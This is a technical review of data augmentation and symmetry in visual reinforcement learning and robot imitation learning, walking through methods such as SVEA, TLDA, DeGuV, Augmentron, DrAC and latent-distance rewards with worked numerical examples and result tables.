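One experiment on printed digits used a network invariant to quarter turns and mirror images. The theory predicted at most 50% accuracy on 6 and on 9, and 90% overall. The network got 63% and 76% on those two digits and 92.5% overall, against 96.6% for an ordinary network. It probably exceeded the bound because a rotated 9 doesn't exactly match a 6 in some fonts, so the network could sometimes tell them apart. On handwritten digits, the invariant network was also less accurate on 2, scoring 91.8% against 98.6%, because a flipped 2 can look like a 5.

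A simulated robot experiment tested a mirror-equivariant policy trained on 400 human-style demonstrations. In some episodes the robot had to stack a triangle on a cube, and in the others it had to push the cube to one side of the table and the triangle to the other. Mirroring the picture and the movement together is correct for stacking but wrong for sorting, because the mirrored demonstration pushes each object to the wrong side. If a fraction c of the episodes are stacking, the equivariant policy's best possible success rate is 0.5 + 0.5c, or 75% for an even mix. Its scores followed this line closely, while an ordinary network's scores stayed about the same for every mix.

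Sorting shows that flipping the action isn't always enough. The physics of pushing is symmetric, but the instructions aren't.

Wang and colleagues tested the opposite case in their 2022 paper. They randomly mirrored the camera image at every step, left to right, top to bottom or both, while leaving the robot and its task unchanged. The correct movement then didn't depend on the flip, so the agent should have been invariant to flips rather than equivariant. The equivariant agent barely learned, whereas an ordinary network still learned a useful policy.

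In the same paper's experiments, plain augmentation had much the same benefits and drawbacks as building symmetry into the network. The network had to judge how far a group of three toy ducks had turned between two pictures. Rotating both pictures together doesn't normally change the answer, but in one version the researchers reversed the answer's sign whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. The sign makes no difference for two of the eight possible turns (0 and 180 degrees), and an invariant network can be right only half the time on the other six. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, which the results matched. An ordinary network also got worse in this version when it was trained on rotated copies. In the versions where the symmetry was extrinsic, such as the one with a tilted view, training on the copies improved the ordinary network until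 it nearly matched the equivariant one.

Extrinsic symmetry can hurt performance, though. In another sorting task, Wang and colleagues shaded the two sides of the table in different greys drawn from ten shades, always with an odd-numbered shade on the left and an even-numbered one on the right. A mirrored picture had the shades the wrong way round and could never occur, so the equivariant policy could in principle solve the task. But to do so it had to learn which shades belonged on which side, and it succeeded 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for the ordinary network. As with SmolVLA's red and blue balls, the information was in the picture but hard to use.

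### A reward that should ignore the flip

Flips can be right for one part of an agent and wrong for another. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them on a vision-language model that supplies the reward. The model encodes images and text as vectors in a shared space. The reward for an observation is the cosine similarity between its vector and that of a written goal, such as "pole vertically upright on top of the cart".

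These rewards are noisy, and a pole leaning 15 degrees left may get a noticeably different reward from one leaning 15 degrees right. The researchers correct this with what they call a contrastive augmentation loss. For each observation, the designer chooses one set of altered images, o⁺, that should earn the same reward, and another set, o⁻, that should not. The loss is

L = β · std(r(o), r(o⁺)) − (1 − β) · std(r(o), r(o⁻))

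where std is the standard deviation of the rewards listed, and β is 0.5. In cart-pole, o⁺ is the image flipped left to right and o⁻ is the image flipped upside down. Suppose the rewards are 0.30 for the original, 0.26 for its mirror image and 0.20 for the upside-down one. The standard deviation of two numbers is half their difference, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.015. If training moves the mirror image's reward to 0.30 and the upside-down image's to 0.10, the loss falls to −0.05.

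The second term keeps the model from collapsing to the same reward for every image, but it favors a difference in either direction. If the upside-down image had scored 0.50 instead of 0.10, the loss would be the same. The original model must therefore already tend to score upright images higher, and Koussios and colleagues found that their method can't fix a model that doesn't understand the scene.

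Training adjusts only the weights added to the image encoder, about 0.2% of the total. The table gives the distance between the model's reward and the true one (lower is better), measured with EPIC, which ignores differences that don't affect the best behaviour.

| Task | Should earn the same reward | Should differ | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | Flipped left to right | Flipped upside down | 0.43 | 0.28 |
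| Move an arm to a target | Rotated by up to 40° | An earlier image | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Turn a cube in a robot hand | Rotated by up to 30° | The opposite view | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The agents also learned faster with the adjusted rewards. For comparison, the reward model trained on pairwise judgements of which image was better needed about 5,600 judgements on cart-pole, 13,500 on the arm task and 8,800 on the cube task to do as well. A program with access to the true reward made these judgements, so people might need more. On cart-pole, other values of β gave worse results, though only two runs support this. Averaging the rewards of an image and its altered copies, with no training, also did worse.

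In these main experiments, the model first trained on the true reward until it could partly solve each task. The comparison is still fair because the unadjusted model had the same pretraining, but this setup makes the method look more independent of the true reward than it is. In a separate test without that pretraining, the agent learned cart-pole only with the extra training.

For cart-pole, Koussios and colleagues list the true reward as minus the square of the pole's angular velocity. By that formula, a pole hanging still earns as much as one standing still, so the upside-down image should have the same reward as the original. They may have meant the pole's angle, which would fit the rest of the experiment.

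The left-right flip is sound here because the reward depends only on the state. It requires r(s) = r(Ms), which is true in cart-pole for the same reason that V(s) = V(Ms), but the same push doesn't have to be equally good in both states. The agent's policy receives the positions and speeds directly rather than through the image encoder, so it can still tell which way the pole leans.

A policy that relied on an encoder trained to ignore the same flip would push the same way whichever way the pole leaned, and the pole would fall. But the effect depends on where the designer imposes the invariance. The contrastive augmentation loss equalises only the reward, which is a single number. If the goal text had the vector (1, 0), the image vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) would both get a reward of 0.6, but a policy could still tell which way the pole leaned from the second number. A penalty that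 pulled the two image vectors together would remove that difference.

Whether a flip is valid also depends on the goal. Koussios and colleagues found no valid flip for MountainCar, in which a car has to climb the hill on the right. The true reward rises as the car moves right, so a mirrored position earns a different reward. They used another kind of training loss instead. They expect more complicated tasks to need different treatment at different stages. For example, a robot may be able to grasp an object the same way whatever its orientation, but then have to put it down in one particular place.

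## Augmenting only the pixels judged irrelevant

Shifts, recolourings and flips act on the whole image, so they affect the objects that matter to the task as well as the background. Several methods try to change only the parts of the image that don't matter. To find those parts, they rely on the agent's behaviour, the reward, a person who marks the image, or a written description of the task.

### Changing everything but keeping the learning target clean

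Other methods still apply strong augmentations, such as random convolution and random overlay, to the whole image, but change how the agent learns from the altered copies. Random overlay blends the observation o with an unrelated picture I, giving αo + (1 − α)I. With α = 0.5, a pixel value of 200 becomes a value between 100 and 227, and 50 becomes a value between 25 and 152. A blended value of 120 could have come from either, but an object covers many pixels, so its outline usually remains visible.

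SODA, which Hansen and Wang introduced in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2021), keeps these strong augmentations out of policy learning. It uses them only in an extra loss, which trains the encoder to give an image and its augmented copy matching outputs. Like CURL's contrastive loss, this loss doesn't use the reward.

In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) identify two reasons why strong augmentation makes training unstable. The first is noise in the critic's target. In the DrQ example, the target was 52.48. If the critic values two recoloured copies of the next observation at 30 and 70, the target becomes 30.7 or 70.3, depending on which copy is drawn. The second is that altered images can dominate training so heavily that the critic gets the original images wrong too.

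Their method, SVEA, computes the target y from the original next observation. It then trains the critic on both the original current observation and an altered copy, with the same target for each:

L = 0.5 · (Q(s, a) − y)² + 0.5 · (Q(f(s, ν), a) − y)²

The policy trains only on the originals, but it shares the critic's encoder and so gains some tolerance of altered images. ("Original" is relative here, because SVEA still applies a small random shift to every image.)

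Hansen and colleagues tested six augmentations on five control tasks, and SVEA learned faster than DrQ in 27 of the 30 cases. With random convolution, DrQ could match SVEA by averaging over more copies, but this took about six times as long.

SVEA makes a strong augmentation safer to train with, but the designer still chooses the augmentation. On tests with video backgrounds, SVEA scored 819 on Walker Walk with overlay and 612 with random convolution. On tests with changed colours, convolution was slightly ahead on all five tasks. Wang and colleagues, whose method splits encodings into content and style, call this dependence on the augmentation "generalization bias" and reduce it by picking one of the two augmentations at random each time.

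The unaltered half of SVEA's training data can also preserve information that the augmentation removes. Suppose reaching left is worth 10 when the ball on the left is red and 0 when it is blue, the two cases are equally common, and the augmentation gives each ball one of twelve hues at random, including red and blue. If the critic trains only on altered images, a ball that appears red is equally likely to come from either case, so the critic learns a value of 5 for every colour. With SVEA's equal mix of altered and unaltered images, 13 out of 14 balls that appear red really were red, so the critic can learn 9.3 for red and 0.7 for blue, and it learns 5 only for the ten other hues.

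The same protection doesn't apply to flips. If the augmentation mirrors every altered copy in the cart-pole example, half of the training pictures are mirrored, and the critic again assigns both pushes the same value.

### Protecting the pixels that affect the agent's choice

*Don't Touch What Matters* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed task-aware Lipschitz data augmentation (TLDA). A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. TLDA estimates such a ratio for every pixel to measure how strongly the policy reacts when that part of the image changes.

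It first perturbs a small area around pixel (i, j) and leaves the rest of the image alone. If o is the original observation and o_ij the perturbed one, the pixel's sensitivity is

K_ij = D(π(o_ij), π(o)) / d(o_ij, o)

where d is the distance between the two images and D is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. Suppose the policy pushes right with probability 0.9, and perturbing the robot's arm lowers this to 0.6. D is then 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. If the distance between the images is 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.6.

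TLDA augments only the pixels with below-average sensitivity. If an image had four equal areas, with sensitivities of 0.6 for the arm, 0.12 for a block and 0.04 each for the table and the wall, the average would be 0.2 and TLDA would augment everything except the arm. It would augment the block even though the policy is three times as sensitive to it as to the wall, because the arm's high sensitivity raises the average.

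Yuan and colleagues support the method with a bound on how much an augmentation can change a Q-value. For rewards no larger than r_max in size, the change is at most

2 · r_max · (K · d_max + 1) / (1 − γ)

where K is the policy's Lipschitz constant and d_max is the largest distance by which the augmentation moves an image. The bound is true but doesn't help. Every Q-value lies between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ), so two Q-values can never differ by more than 2 · r_max/(1 − γ), and the bound is at least that large even when K is zero. The case for TLDA therefore rests on the experiments.

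To check whether it matters which pixels stay intact, they also trained an agent that preserved random patches of the image. This agent did worse on some tasks, so leaving some original pixels in place isn't enough. On five control tasks, each tested with new colours and with video backgrounds, TLDA beat the earlier methods in 7 of 10 cases. It lost on Cartpole Swingup in both tests, and with video backgrounds its better score was 671, against 782 for SVEA.

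In the CARLA driving simulator, agents trained with TLDA drove 100 metres in 52% of attempts in the training weather, and those trained with SVEA did so in 49%. In four unseen kinds of weather, TLDA was clearly the best of the three methods tested but still failed more than 80% of the time. It succeeded in 7.6% to 18% of attempts, compared with 1.2% to 8.8% for SVEA and less than 1% for DrQ.

### When the mask depends on what the agent already uses

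TLDA measures which pixels affect the current policy's actions, and these aren't necessarily the pixels that matter for the task. Early in training, an agent that has never touched the block may choose the same action wherever the block lies. The policy's sensitivity to the block is then close to zero, so TLDA scrambles the block's pixels. The critic trains on images where the block is hard to see, which encourages the agent to keep ignoring it.

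TLDA can also make the opposite mistake and preserve irrelevant pixels. Suppose a poster hangs on the side of the room where the agent usually earns its reward, and the policy comes to rely on it. TLDA then leaves the poster unchanged, although randomising it would have broken that dependence.

TLDA has some defence against the first mistake because its critic also trains on unaltered images, as SVEA's does, so the agent can still learn that the block affects the reward. Once the policy starts to react to the block, TLDA will protect the block, because it recomputes the sensitivities at every training step. The poster is harder to handle because it does predict reward in the training scene, so neither the reward nor the unaltered images would teach the agent to ignore it.

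An experiment by Yuan and colleagues provides a rough test. They trained agents to reach for or push an object with a simulated robot arm, then changed the colours of the arm or of the platform under the object.

| Task | Scene | DrQ | SVEA | TLDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | As in training | 136 | 49 | 124 |
| Reach | Arm recoloured | 68 | 21 | 55 |
| Reach | Platform recoloured | 0.8 | 24 | 89 |
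| Push | As in training | 141 | 42 | 109 |
| Push | Arm recoloured | 88 | 21 | 60 |
| Push | Platform recoloured | 4 | 34 | 95 |

TLDA kept 72% of its score on the reaching task when the platform changed colour, but only 44% when the arm did. On the pushing task it kept 87% and 55%. The circularity objection predicts this pattern, because the policy probably reacts strongly to the arm, so TLDA protects the arm's pixels and the agent rarely trains on an arm of another colour. But SVEA protects no pixels and also lost more of its score when the arm changed colour than when the platform did, especially on the pushing task. The protection may therefore not be the cause, and a recoloured arm may simply be harder to cope with.

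### Masks that the reward trains

A designer can train a second network to produce the mask, instead of measuring the policy's sensitivity. *DeGuV* does this with a depth camera, which records how far away each point is. Its masking network turns the depth image into a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and DeGuV multiplies the colour image by these numbers. The critic's loss trains the masking network, so the mask keeps a pixel if it helps to predict reward. Recolouring the scene doesn't change the depths, so an image and its recoloured copy get the same mask.

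DeGuV kept an average of 82.5% of its training score when colours, textures and lighting changed in four simulated robot tasks, such as lifting an object and opening a door. The best of the five other methods tested kept 55.9%. On the hardest version of the lifting task, DeGuV scored 227 and none of the others exceeded 24, though scores varied widely between runs. DeGuV also uses SVEA's training scheme and a contrastive loss, so the mask may not account for the whole gain.

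In one example from the lifting task, the mask let through 16% of the image. MaDi, an earlier method that computes its mask from the colour image, let through 76% in an easy scene and 54% in a hard one.

DeGuV goes further than augmentation because it applies its mask when the agent acts too, so the policy never receives the hidden pixels. TLDA's agent still receives the whole image when it acts and could learn to use any part of it. DeGuV converts the masking network's output to a number between 0 and 1 with a function that is flat outside that range. Once a pixel's output falls below zero, that pixel provides no training signal, and it can reappear only if training on other pixels changes the network's shared weights.

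A depth mask can miss features that depth doesn't capture. A red ball and a blue ball of the same size produce the same depth image, so the mask tends to show both or hide both. Showing both is harmless because their colours remain in the picture. A painted line on a table is riskier because it doesn't appear in the depth image. If the line is always in the same place, the masking network can learn to keep that part of the image, but if the line moves, the network can't find it.

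### Masks from people and from task descriptions

A person who knows the task can avoid these mistakes by marking the relevant region by hand. Hattori, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) did this for farm robots that learn from human demonstrations, in *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning*. A person marks the relevant region in the first frame of each demonstration, and object-tracking software locates it in the remaining frames. Their method, DRAIL, covers everything outside that region with random fractal textures.

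DRAIL also alters the inside of the mask, in ways its designers choose for each task. In one task, the robot had to pick up an artificial tomato. All the demonstrations showed red tomatoes, and the designers recoloured some of them yellow-green or orange. The test used orange and yellow tomatoes and added unrelated objects to the background. The table combines results from two starting arrangements, with ten attempts each.

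| Training images | Demonstration scene | Test scene |
|---|---|---|
| Both regions altered | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Only the tomato region altered | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Only the background altered | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| No alteration | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Altering only the background failed completely, because it left everything the robot handled untouched and the robot had learned to look for a red tomato. Wang and colleagues similarly criticise methods that cut out the objects and discard the background, because an object's own colour, texture and lighting can be irrelevant and the agent can overfit to them.

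Which changes inside the mask are irrelevant depends on the task. If a greenhouse robot had to pick only ripe tomatoes, colouring the tomatoes yellow-green in its training images would teach it to pick unripe ones. Hattori and colleagues accounted for this in a task where a robot had to reach for the most damaged leaf on a real lettuce. The extra leaves they pasted onto the lettuce in the training images had little or no damage, so the correct target stayed the same. The robot chose the right leaf in 80% of 15 attempts, against 47% without augmentation. They acknowledge that the masks and alterations take manual work, and suggest automating the search for good ones in future work.

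Marking each demonstration by hand is impractical when there are thousands. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) uses the written task instruction instead. A language model turns the instruction into search terms, and an image segmentation model finds the matching objects in the video. The robot's recorded joint positions show which pixels belong to its arms. Augmentron keeps the arms and the task objects, and an image generator produces a new room or table surface around them. It generates each scene once and renders it from every camera's position, so the views are consistent and the background doesn't flicker.

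They fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,793 demonstrations of three tasks: placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. The table gives success rates over 150 attempts. The first two models trained for 30,000 steps on equal amounts of data. The other three trained for 45,000 steps on larger sets, and the Augmentron set was 50% larger than each of the other two.

| Training data | Familiar scene | Extra objects on the table | Steel table surface |
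|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 66.7% | 18.0% | 50.7% |
| Half real, half Augmentron | 76.7% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| Real plus Augmentron | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| Real plus RoboEngine | 57.3% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| Real plus masked noise | 68.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |

RoboEngine, an earlier method, generates backgrounds frame by frame. Masked noise uses the same kind of mask but fills the rest of the image with static, blur, large blocks, black or distorted colours. It did about as well as RoboEngine or better in all but one comparison, which suggests that realistic backgrounds matter less than one might expect. We can't tell how much the mask itself contributed, because nobody trained a model with the same noise over the whole image.

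The gains also varied by task. In the familiar scene, replacing half of the real data with Augmentron's data lowered success on the cup task from 86% to 72% and raised it on the vase task from 46% to 70%. Each figure comes from 50 attempts and each model was trained only once, so the drop on the cup task could be chance.

Augmentron treats an object as irrelevant unless the task description gives a reason to look for it. If a demonstrator steered the cup around a glass that the instruction didn't mention, the new background might replace the glass. The recorded movement would still curve around the spot where the glass had been, and the model would learn that the glass doesn't affect the path. The test by Tandon and colleagues added only irrelevant objects, so it doesn't cover this case.

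### Choosing the augmentation by its training score

The method in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) instead learns which augmentation to use for each game and applies it to the whole image.

It builds on PPO, which compares the probability of a past action under the current policy with its probability when the agent took it. Altering the image upsets this comparison. If the policy gives an action a probability of 0.8 in the original image and 0.4 in a recoloured one, the ratio is 0.5 even though the policy hasn't changed. The method, DrAC, therefore leaves PPO's own objective on the original images and subtracts two penalties from it:

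J = J_PPO − α · (G_π + G_V)

G_π = KL(π(s), π(f(s, ν)))

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s, ν)))²

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal. The penalties push the policy and the value, but not the encoder, towards invariance.

To choose an augmentation f, the method uses a bandit, an algorithm that balances trying options against repeating the best one so far. There are eight options, including crops, colour changes, flips and rotations. At update t, the bandit picks the one with the highest

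R(f) + c · √(ln t / N(f))

where R(f) is the average recent training score with that augmentation, N(f) is how often the bandit has used it, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose c is 1 and the bandit has made 50 updates, 40 with crops that averaged 6.0 and 10 with colour jitter that averaged 5.5. Crops get 6.0 + 0.31 and jitter gets 5.5 + 0.63, so the bandit chooses crops again. If it had used jitter only twice, jitter would get 6.9 and another try.

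The preferred augmentation differed between games. Crops won most often, and colour changes won in several games. The designer can see which augmentation won but not why. Colour jitter might win because colour is irrelevant in that game. It might also win in a game where colour matters slightly, because it stabilises training, as random shifts seem to. The penalties would push the agent to ignore colour in both cases.

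The training score also can't reveal a mistake that doesn't lower it. If the red ball is always on the left in the training levels, an agent that ignores colour scores just as well, and the bandit may settle on colour jitter. The agent then fails when the balls swap places. A related problem appeared in the sliding puzzles, where the recolouring that de Oliveira and colleagues chose for fast learning didn't always help on altered pictures.

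Choosing augmentations by hand also leads to mistakes. Hue changes are a standard augmentation, yet they made SmolVLA pick the wrong ball, and random convolution worked worse for SVEA than overlay on video backgrounds. A bandit protects against errors that show up during training. If its options included flips for a cart-pole agent, the training score would drop and it would soon choose something else, whereas a designer who was sure of the symmetry might attribute the drop to the learning rate.

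Both approaches still require knowing how the agent's surroundings will differ from the training scene. All four versions of the tomato robot did equally well in the demonstration scene, so choosing among them by performance there could not have singled out the one that worked in the test.

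## Rewards computed as distance in an augmentation-trained latent space

Unlike an external reward, a reward computed as the distance between two encodings cannot correct an encoder that has dropped information the task needs. If the encoder ignores the block's position, so does the reward, and the augmentation has in effect changed the goal.

In *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023) compute a reward from distance in an augmentation-trained latent space, for robots that learn from camera images and a few demonstrations. They call this distance the augmentation-invariant distance metric (ADM).

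### A bonus for staying near a demonstration

Zhao and colleagues' agents have an external reward, but it is sparse. On the real robot, completing the task gives a reward of 100 and every other step gives −1. A robot that moves at random almost never completes the task, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore add a bonus when the robot's situation resembles one from a demonstration.

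After each step, the method encodes the new observation and finds the demonstration image with the nearest encoding. Suppose this is image t of a demonstration that ends at image T. If the distance is at most ε, the reward for the step becomes

r + α^(T−t) · rₑ

where r is the ordinary reward, rₑ is 1 and α is 0.98. Otherwise the agent gets only r. The threshold ε is the average distance between successive demonstration images, so "near" means about one step away.

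An agent close to an image 50 steps before the end of a demonstration gets a bonus of 0.36, which reduces the penalty for that step from 1 to 0.64. The penalty is 0.18 near an image 10 steps before the end and zero near the final image. The agent therefore loses less per step the further it gets along the demonstration.

The critic and the policy share a separate encoder, which the critic trains in the usual way. The ADM encoder affects them only through the bonus.

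### Cropped images in, full images out

The ADM encoder is part of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over vectors of 16 numbers, and training draws a vector z from it. A third network predicts the next vector from z and the action a:

ẑ′ = Az + Ba + c

It computes A, B and c from z, so the prediction is linear around each point but can vary across the latent space.

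Training takes a step (o, a, o′) from the replay buffer and crops both images at random from 128 to 112 pixels. With f for the crop and q for the distributions over vectors, it minimises the average of

−log p(o | z) − log p(o′ | ẑ′) + KL(q(z | f(o)) ‖ N(0, I)) + λ · KL(q(ẑ′ | z, a) ‖ q(z′ | f(o′)))

The first term is small when the decoder can rebuild the current image from z, and the second is small when it can rebuild the next image from the predicted vector. The third keeps the encodings close to a standard normal distribution. The fourth makes the predicted distribution match the one that the encoder produces from the next image, and λ sets its weight.

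The encoder receives cropped images, but the decoder has to rebuild the full ones. The distance between two observations is then

d = ‖E(f(o₁)) − E(f(o₂))‖

where E is the encoder.

This loss differs from a penalty that pulls the encodings of two crops together, because the decoder needs the block's position before the crop to rebuild the full image. If the robot's base is visible and always in the same place in the full image, the encoder can use it to work out how far the crop has shifted everything and correct for the shift. It can then give every crop of an image the same vector and still record where the block is.

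On a bare background, the crop leaves no such clue. A block at pixel 30 of the crop could have been anywhere from pixel 30 to 46 of the original, so the decoder can at best smear the block over that range. The smear for a block at pixel 30 still differs from the smear for one at pixel 80, so the loss pushes the encoder to keep those positions apart, much as CURL's negatives do. But then the encoder isn't invariant to the crop, because two crops of one image can show the block up to 16 pixels apart and get different vectors. This makes the distance noisy. In such a scene, the loss can't produce a distance that both ignores the crop and reflects the block's position.

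### What the ADM experiments tested

Zhao and colleagues first checked their distance measure in a U-shaped maze with a movable green dot. They placed the dot at three positions, a, b and c, with b closer to a than c is.

| Measure | Distance from a to b | Distance from a to c | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Pixels | 4.102 | 4.178 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder without the dynamics model | 0.180 | 0.015 | 11.76 |
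| ADM | 1.092 | 2.255 | 0.48 |

The plain autoencoder put the far position more than ten times closer than the near one. Rewards like that of Nair and colleagues, who also used a variational autoencoder without a dynamics model, may have the same problem, though this test covered only one set of three positions. Zhao and colleagues left out the augmentations in this test, so the result supports the dynamics model but provides no evidence about the crops.

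They then trained simulated robot arms to lift a block, open a door, stack blocks and move a soda can, with 5 to 20 demonstrations per task. Their method learned faster than three others on all four tasks, with the biggest lead on the two hardest. On a real arm, it reached a 100% success rate on three tasks.

| Real task | Demonstrations | Robot steps needed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a blue patch | 5 | 628 | 26 minutes |
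| Reach a red block | 10 | 2,714 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 2,122 | 2 hours 32 minutes |

To find out which parts of the method mattered, they started from RAD with the demonstrations in its replay buffer, then added more frequent sampling of demonstrations, limits on the critic's targets, and finally the bonus. The bonus slowed learning at the very beginning but made the largest difference on the can task, which takes about 90 steps.

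The results show that a bonus based on this distance can help. They don't show whether making the distance tolerate crops contributed, because the distance encoder was never trained without crops.

### A block on a bare table

An example can show how an exactly invariant distance would affect a goal. Suppose a camera looks straight down at an unmarked table one metre wide that exactly fills an 84-pixel frame, so each pixel covers about 1.2 cm. The goal photograph shows a block in the middle of the table, with the robot's arm out of view. The reward is minus the distance between the encodings of the current image and the photograph, and the encoder is exactly invariant to DrQ's shifts of up to 4 pixels.

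A 4-pixel shift moves the block 4.8 cm in the picture, so any block within 4.8 cm of the centre, measured along each side of the table, gets the maximum reward. Two shifted copies of one image can differ by 8 pixels, which extends this range to 9.5 cm. The class of images that the encoder treats as the same is larger still, because shifts can be combined. Seventeen 4-pixel shifts take the block from 10 cm to 90 cm across the table, and the camera could take every intermediate picture.

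| Block's distance from the goal | One shift turns one image into the other | The two images have a shifted copy in common | A chain of shifts connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels (3.6 cm) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 pixels (8.3 cm) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 25 pixels (30 cm) | No | No | Yes |

All three rows get a reward of zero, the same as the goal. The encoder can still register the block's colour and which way it is turned, and the distance between blocks if there are two, but not where a single block lies on the table.

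A cross painted in the middle of the table would break the chain, as landmarks do, so an invariant encoder could give a block 30 cm from the cross a different vector from the goal's. But a loss that only pulls augmented copies of an image together doesn't require the encoder to record the distance between block and cross, so the designer still needs something like ADM's decoder or CURL's negatives to preserve it.

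The landmark also has to stay fixed. If the goal photograph shows the gripper holding the block, the gripper can't serve as a landmark, because it moves with the block. On the unmarked table, a robot could match that photograph by gripping the block wherever it lay.

### The cheapest state that counts as the goal

Since every state in the goal's class pays the same, the agent does best by reaching whichever member costs it least on the way.

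On the bare table, the starting state often already has the same encoding as the goal. With the block 30 cm from the middle and the arm out of view, the agent gets the maximum reward. If it reaches for the block, the arm comes into view. Suppose this puts the encoding at a distance of 2 from the goal's, and moving the block takes 15 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, moving the block lowers the return by about 28, with no later gain. The best policy under this reward is to keep the arm out of view, and more training would only make the agent do so more reliably.

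The closest experimental parallel to this is what *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) calls the arm matching problem. In one simulated task, a robot must push a green block into place and open a drawer to match a goal image. Earlier methods learned to match the arm's position in the goal image but left the block where it was.

Zheng and colleagues examined the values that one of those methods had learned on top of autoencoder features. The method gave a high value to an image in which the gripper was in the right place but the block was not. During a successful attempt, the value fell when the robot picked up the block, since this took the arm away from its final position, and rose again as the arm returned. They suggest that the features ignored the block's position.

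They don't attribute this to augmentation. The agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, so they couldn't search for a shortcut by trial and error. No published experiment seems to show an agent exploiting a merger that an augmentation caused. For now, the bare-table case is derived from the definition of invariance and assumes that the invariance is exact.

The argument is weaker if the encoder is only approximately invariant to shifts. Suppose the encodings of an image and its shifted copy are up to 0.05 apart. The block 25 pixels from the goal is seven shifts away, so its encoding can be up to 0.35 from the goal's. At that distance, leaving the block alone gives a reward of −0.35 per step, or a discounted total of −35 if the episode never ends. Moving it gives a total of −28, so the agent should move it. If the episode ends after 50 steps, leaving the block alone gives a total of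 only about −14, and the agent should do nothing. The real goal has the highest reward in both cases, but whether the agent moves the block there depends on how much of the difference between the encodings remains after training and how long the episode lasts.

An external reward helps more. In the tasks of Zhao and colleagues, when the encoder confuses a state with the end of a demonstration, the bonus of 1 cancels the penalty for each step, so staying there forever earns 0. An agent that instead finishes the task after ten more steps, without any bonus, earns 100 × 0.99¹⁰ minus 9.6 for the penalties, or about 81. Demonstrations make up at least 15% of every training batch, so the critic learns early that finishing the task is rewarded.

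If the bonus were 3, the agent would earn 2 per step by staying next to the false goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, that adds up to 200, more than the 100 for finishing. Zhao and colleagues never let the bonus exceed the penalty. They introduced this limit to keep the critic's values within known bounds, but it also removes the incentive to stay near the false goal.

Another option is to pay for progress towards the goal and not for being near it. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this with an encoder trained on shifts of up to 4 pixels and brightness changes. For practice, the agent takes as its goal an encoding of an observation up to 50 steps ahead in its recorded experience, or sometimes one from another recording, and adds noise. Closeness to the goal vector g is

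c(e, g) = exp(2 · cos(e, g) − 2)

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0.37 when their cosine similarity is 0.5. The reward is meant to be the change in closeness. (The formula as printed subtracts the new closeness from the old, which would reward moving away, so the sign is probably a misprint.) Without discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the final closeness minus the initial one. An agent therefore can't earn more by lingering, but a false goal still pays as much as the real one.

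### Matching an expert's video

A reward can also come from comparing the agent's behaviour with a video of an expert. *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2024) presents C-LAIfO, a method for cases where the expert's scene has different lighting or colours from the agent's.

A network called the discriminator receives the encodings of two successive observations, z and z′. It learns to output a number D close to 1 if they come from the expert's video and close to 0 if they come from the agent. The agent's reward is

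−log(1 − D(z, z′))

The reward is 0.11 at D = 0.1 and 2.30 at D = 0.9. The agent gets a higher reward when its movements in latent space are harder to distinguish from the expert's.

Giammarino and colleagues divide an observation into "goal-completion information" and visual distractors, and want the encoder to keep only the first. They train it with an InfoNCE loss, as CURL does, on two altered copies of the same three frames. The designer must ensure that both copies contain the same goal-completion information, so choosing the augmentation amounts to deciding which images show the same progress towards the goal. Where only the lighting differed, the researchers varied the brightness. For larger differences, they also changed contrast, saturation and hue, blurred the images, converted them to greyscale and inverted them.

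The table gives average scores over six runs, with the standard deviation. The second and third methods used the same augmentations as C-LAIfO.

| Method | Different lighting | Larger visual differences |
|---|---|---|
| C-LAIfO | 895 ± 37 | 509 ± 235 |
| LAIfO, its predecessor | 65 ± 63 | 206 ± 210 |
| PatchAIL | 18 ± 6 | 122 ± 67 |
| DisentanGAIL | 28 ± 9 | 31 ± 13 |

LAIfO has no contrastive loss, so altering the images was not enough when the lighting differed. With larger differences, scores varied so much between runs that C-LAIfO's lead is less certain.

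C-LAIfO did poorly both without augmentation and with every augmentation at once, a set that added flips in both directions and resized crops. Flips train the encoder to treat a movement to the left and its mirror image as the same progress, which is wrong if the expert is heading somewhere in particular. This may explain the poor result with the full set, but that set also makes the images harder to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Giammarino and colleagues list the need for a well-designed augmentation as a main limitation, and note that one is hard to find for some visual differences.

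They also kept the augmentations out of the reward by having the discriminator compare unaltered images, because training became unstable when they augmented its images too. This limits the noise in the reward, but it doesn't separate any images that the encoder has already learned to treat as the same by training on altered copies.

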